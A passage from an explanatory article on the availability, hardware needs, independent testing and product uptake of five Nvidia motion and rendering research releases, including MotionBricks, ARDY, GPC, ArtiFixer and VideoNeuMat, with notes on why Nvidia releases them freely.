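The shorter range makes little practical difference, because the program joins successive stretches. The variety of skills is harder to compare. NVIDIA's project page advertises "over 350,000 motion skills", but that is the number of clips in the collection, and many of them show people getting around in similar ways. Maier's list of actions in Scene Preview doesn't include picking up a sword, which the character does in the Unreal demonstration. A user could add that action with the editors, but the result would depend on how well the training clips cover it.

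The evidence for the released models' quality is weaker than the evidence in the paper. Maier points out that Nvidia doesn't report a full test of the ONNX files or compare the movement from the two precision settings. The settings can lead the model to choose different tokens, and the difference can grow with each stretch the program generates. Nvidia also doesn't say whether the same performers appear in the training and test clips. If they do, the test could overstate how well the model handles somebody new.

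Nvidia warns that it hasn't validated the robot model's output for controlling a physical robot, or tested how well a real G1 can follow it. The user has to supply a separate controller. Wang and colleagues used one called SONIC, and Nvidia provides its full training code in *GR00T WholeBodyControl*, but a robotics company would still have to connect it to MotionBricks and test the result. So Nvidia's July statement that the "same model" drives the animated character and the robot doesn't mean the downloaded model is ready for a robot.

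Game developers also have to steer characters around obstacles and adapt the movement to each character's proportions. The release includes a Python program for running the model, but Maier doesn't mention a plug-in for Unreal Engine, so a studio would probably have to write the code to connect the model to its own engine.

### What users need for the other papers

ARDY is fairly easy to try. A user can type a sentence such as "A person walks in a circle" and save the result to a file, or steer the character in a web browser. Zhao and colleagues tested the software mainly on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The user needs permission to download Llama 3, the language model that processes the text.

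Nvidia trained all four ARDY models on the proprietary collection. It did better with Kimodo, its slower model for generating whole clips, by releasing some versions trained on the proprietary data and others trained on the open Bones-SEED dataset. Outside researchers can train a new model on Bones-SEED and compare it directly with Nvidia's.

GPC is the least complete of the five. Its code is in ProtoMotions, a collection of software for training simulated bodies that Tessler, Jiang and colleagues released under Apache 2.0 (*ProtoMotions3*, 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start*, as of July users could download the tracking controller, which turns movement codes into joint commands, but the transformer that chooses the codes was "releasing soon". Without the transformer, the controller can't learn the paper's tasks the way Shi and colleagues describe. Users could instead train their own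 transformer with the published workflow.

The released controller was also trained on Bones-SEED instead of the GPC paper's much larger main dataset, so its scores may differ from the published ones. But others can get Bones-SEED and repeat the training.

ArtiFixer needs the most powerful hardware. The released model has 16.9 billion parameters, which take up about 34 GB at two bytes each, more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090. NVIDIA tested it on data-centre processors, including an A100 with 80 GB. The code covers training as well as repair, so a laboratory with enough processors could try to reproduce the whole method.

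VideoNeuMat's files are nearly as large. The full generator for typed descriptions is 27 GB and the one for photographs is 31 GB. Xue and colleagues also offer a 293 MB file of adjustments to the original Wan video model. Somebody who already has Wan can download much less this way, but still needs enough memory to run the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Has anybody else tested them?

No known independent test repeats the main measurements in any of the five papers. Maier's review shows what the MotionBricks release contains, but the timings in it come from Nvidia's own documentation.

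Other developers have adapted the MotionBricks preview. The most substantial example is *MotionBricks-G1-GGML*, which converts the robot model to run on an ordinary processor, or on graphics cards from makers other than Nvidia through a standard called Vulkan. The conversion keeps all 183 million parameters at full precision and includes 15 movement styles. Its documentation has checksums, which let users confirm that they have the right files, but no measurements of speed or movement quality. *MotionBricks Checkpoints (Unitree G1)* copies the weights for an online demo, and *MotionBricks Motius Artifact* packages them for another program. These projects suggest that outsiders can get the model working, but they are not evidence that it outperforms its rivals by as much as Wang and colleagues report.

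*ProtoMotions GTP* describes a related user test from August. Kimodo generated four seconds of a person walking confidently, and a tracking controller made with ProtoMotions carried out the movement on a simulated G1. The user reported that the whole process worked, which is encouraging for ProtoMotions, but the test covered only one walking example and didn't involve GPC.

No one is known to have independently reproduced or benchmarked ARDY, GPC, ArtiFixer or VideoNeuMat. *Dancing Stick Figures*, a dataset paper, used ARDY as a tool but didn't check its published scores. The most useful outside test would be to compare MotionBricks with a commercial game's existing animation system.

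### What has reached products

The solver for snow and sand has gone furthest into shared software, because Newton's users can already run it alongside the engine's other solvers.

Unreal Engine 5.9 Preview, a test version of the engine, includes Kimodo, an Nvidia movement model that isn't one of the five from July. According to NVIDIA's *What's New for Game Developers* (2026), published on 24 November, Kimodo is the first AI model in the engine's new animation framework. An animator can type a description, draw a path or set target poses, and Kimodo generates the movement inside Unreal's timeline editor. It is too slow to respond to a player, so MotionBricks or ARDY would suit a running game better.

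The same post announces updates to two of Nvidia's lighting tools. RTX Dynamic Illumination 3.2 improves how ReSTIR, the technique for sharing light samples, chooses samples from neighbouring pixels. RTX Path Tracing 1.9 has a new nine-step example for developers. The multi-layer method from July isn't in either description. The post also reports that Gaijin Entertainment has integrated DLSS 5, Nvidia's AI software for enhancing game graphics, into its game *War Thunder*. DLSS 5 uses "3D-guided neural rendering", which Edward Liu presented in Nvidia's SIGGRAPH keynote in July, though it wasn't one of the named papers.

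At the July briefing, Nvidia said it also puts research into its Omniverse libraries, which developers use to build and simulate 3D worlds. Moltenbrey reports that the company has made Omniverse open source and split it into separate libraries that work inside other programs. Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Releases Omniverse NuRec Fixer at NeurIPS* describes how Nvidia added an earlier repair tool, Fixer, to the Omniverse software. ArtiFixer would therefore fit well there too.

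In a project described in NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026), Nvidia employee David Wehr took a different approach to repairing scans. He used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct an empty warehouse from scans in which shelves and machinery hid parts of the building. The model interpreted panoramic photographs, built the walls as editable geometry and lined them up with measured 3D points. Nvidia's description doesn't mention ArtiFixer. This approach has an advantage for planning a real warehouse because the user can check the walls against measurements and move any that are wrong.

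ARDY, GPC and VideoNeuMat are still research releases. People can use the code, but Nvidia hasn't announced a product that includes them.

### Why Nvidia gives them away

Nvidia earns most of its money from processors, so it can benefit from free software that makes people want to buy them. The standalone version of MotionBricks requires an Nvidia graphics card, and Zhao and colleagues list three generations of Nvidia processors as supported hardware for ARDY. Google DeepMind and Nvidia's *MuJoCo Warp*, one of Newton's solvers, can run on an ordinary processor for development but needs an Nvidia card to run fast. Nvidia also promoted its RTX PRO workstations and DGX desktop computers in its July post about the papers.

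A studio that builds its animation system around MotionBricks has a reason to keep buying Nvidia cards, since switching would mean converting the model and testing it again. The Vulkan version, made outside Nvidia, shows that conversion is possible, at least for the preview. Games on consoles or phones without Nvidia hardware would need a similar conversion.

Downloading the models saves outside developers the expense of training them. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the final training runs would cost about $39,000 for MotionBricks and $45,000 for ArtiFixer, not counting earlier failed experiments. For the movement models, the data are probably worth more than the computing time. A small studio couldn't easily record that much movement, but it can use a model trained on those recordings without paying Nvidia for a licence.

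Developers can adjust the released weights, but they can't retrain the model with more vaulting or climbing clips because they don't have the original training clips. If they need those skills, their practical options are to train a new model on Bones-SEED and additional recordings or wait for Nvidia's next release.
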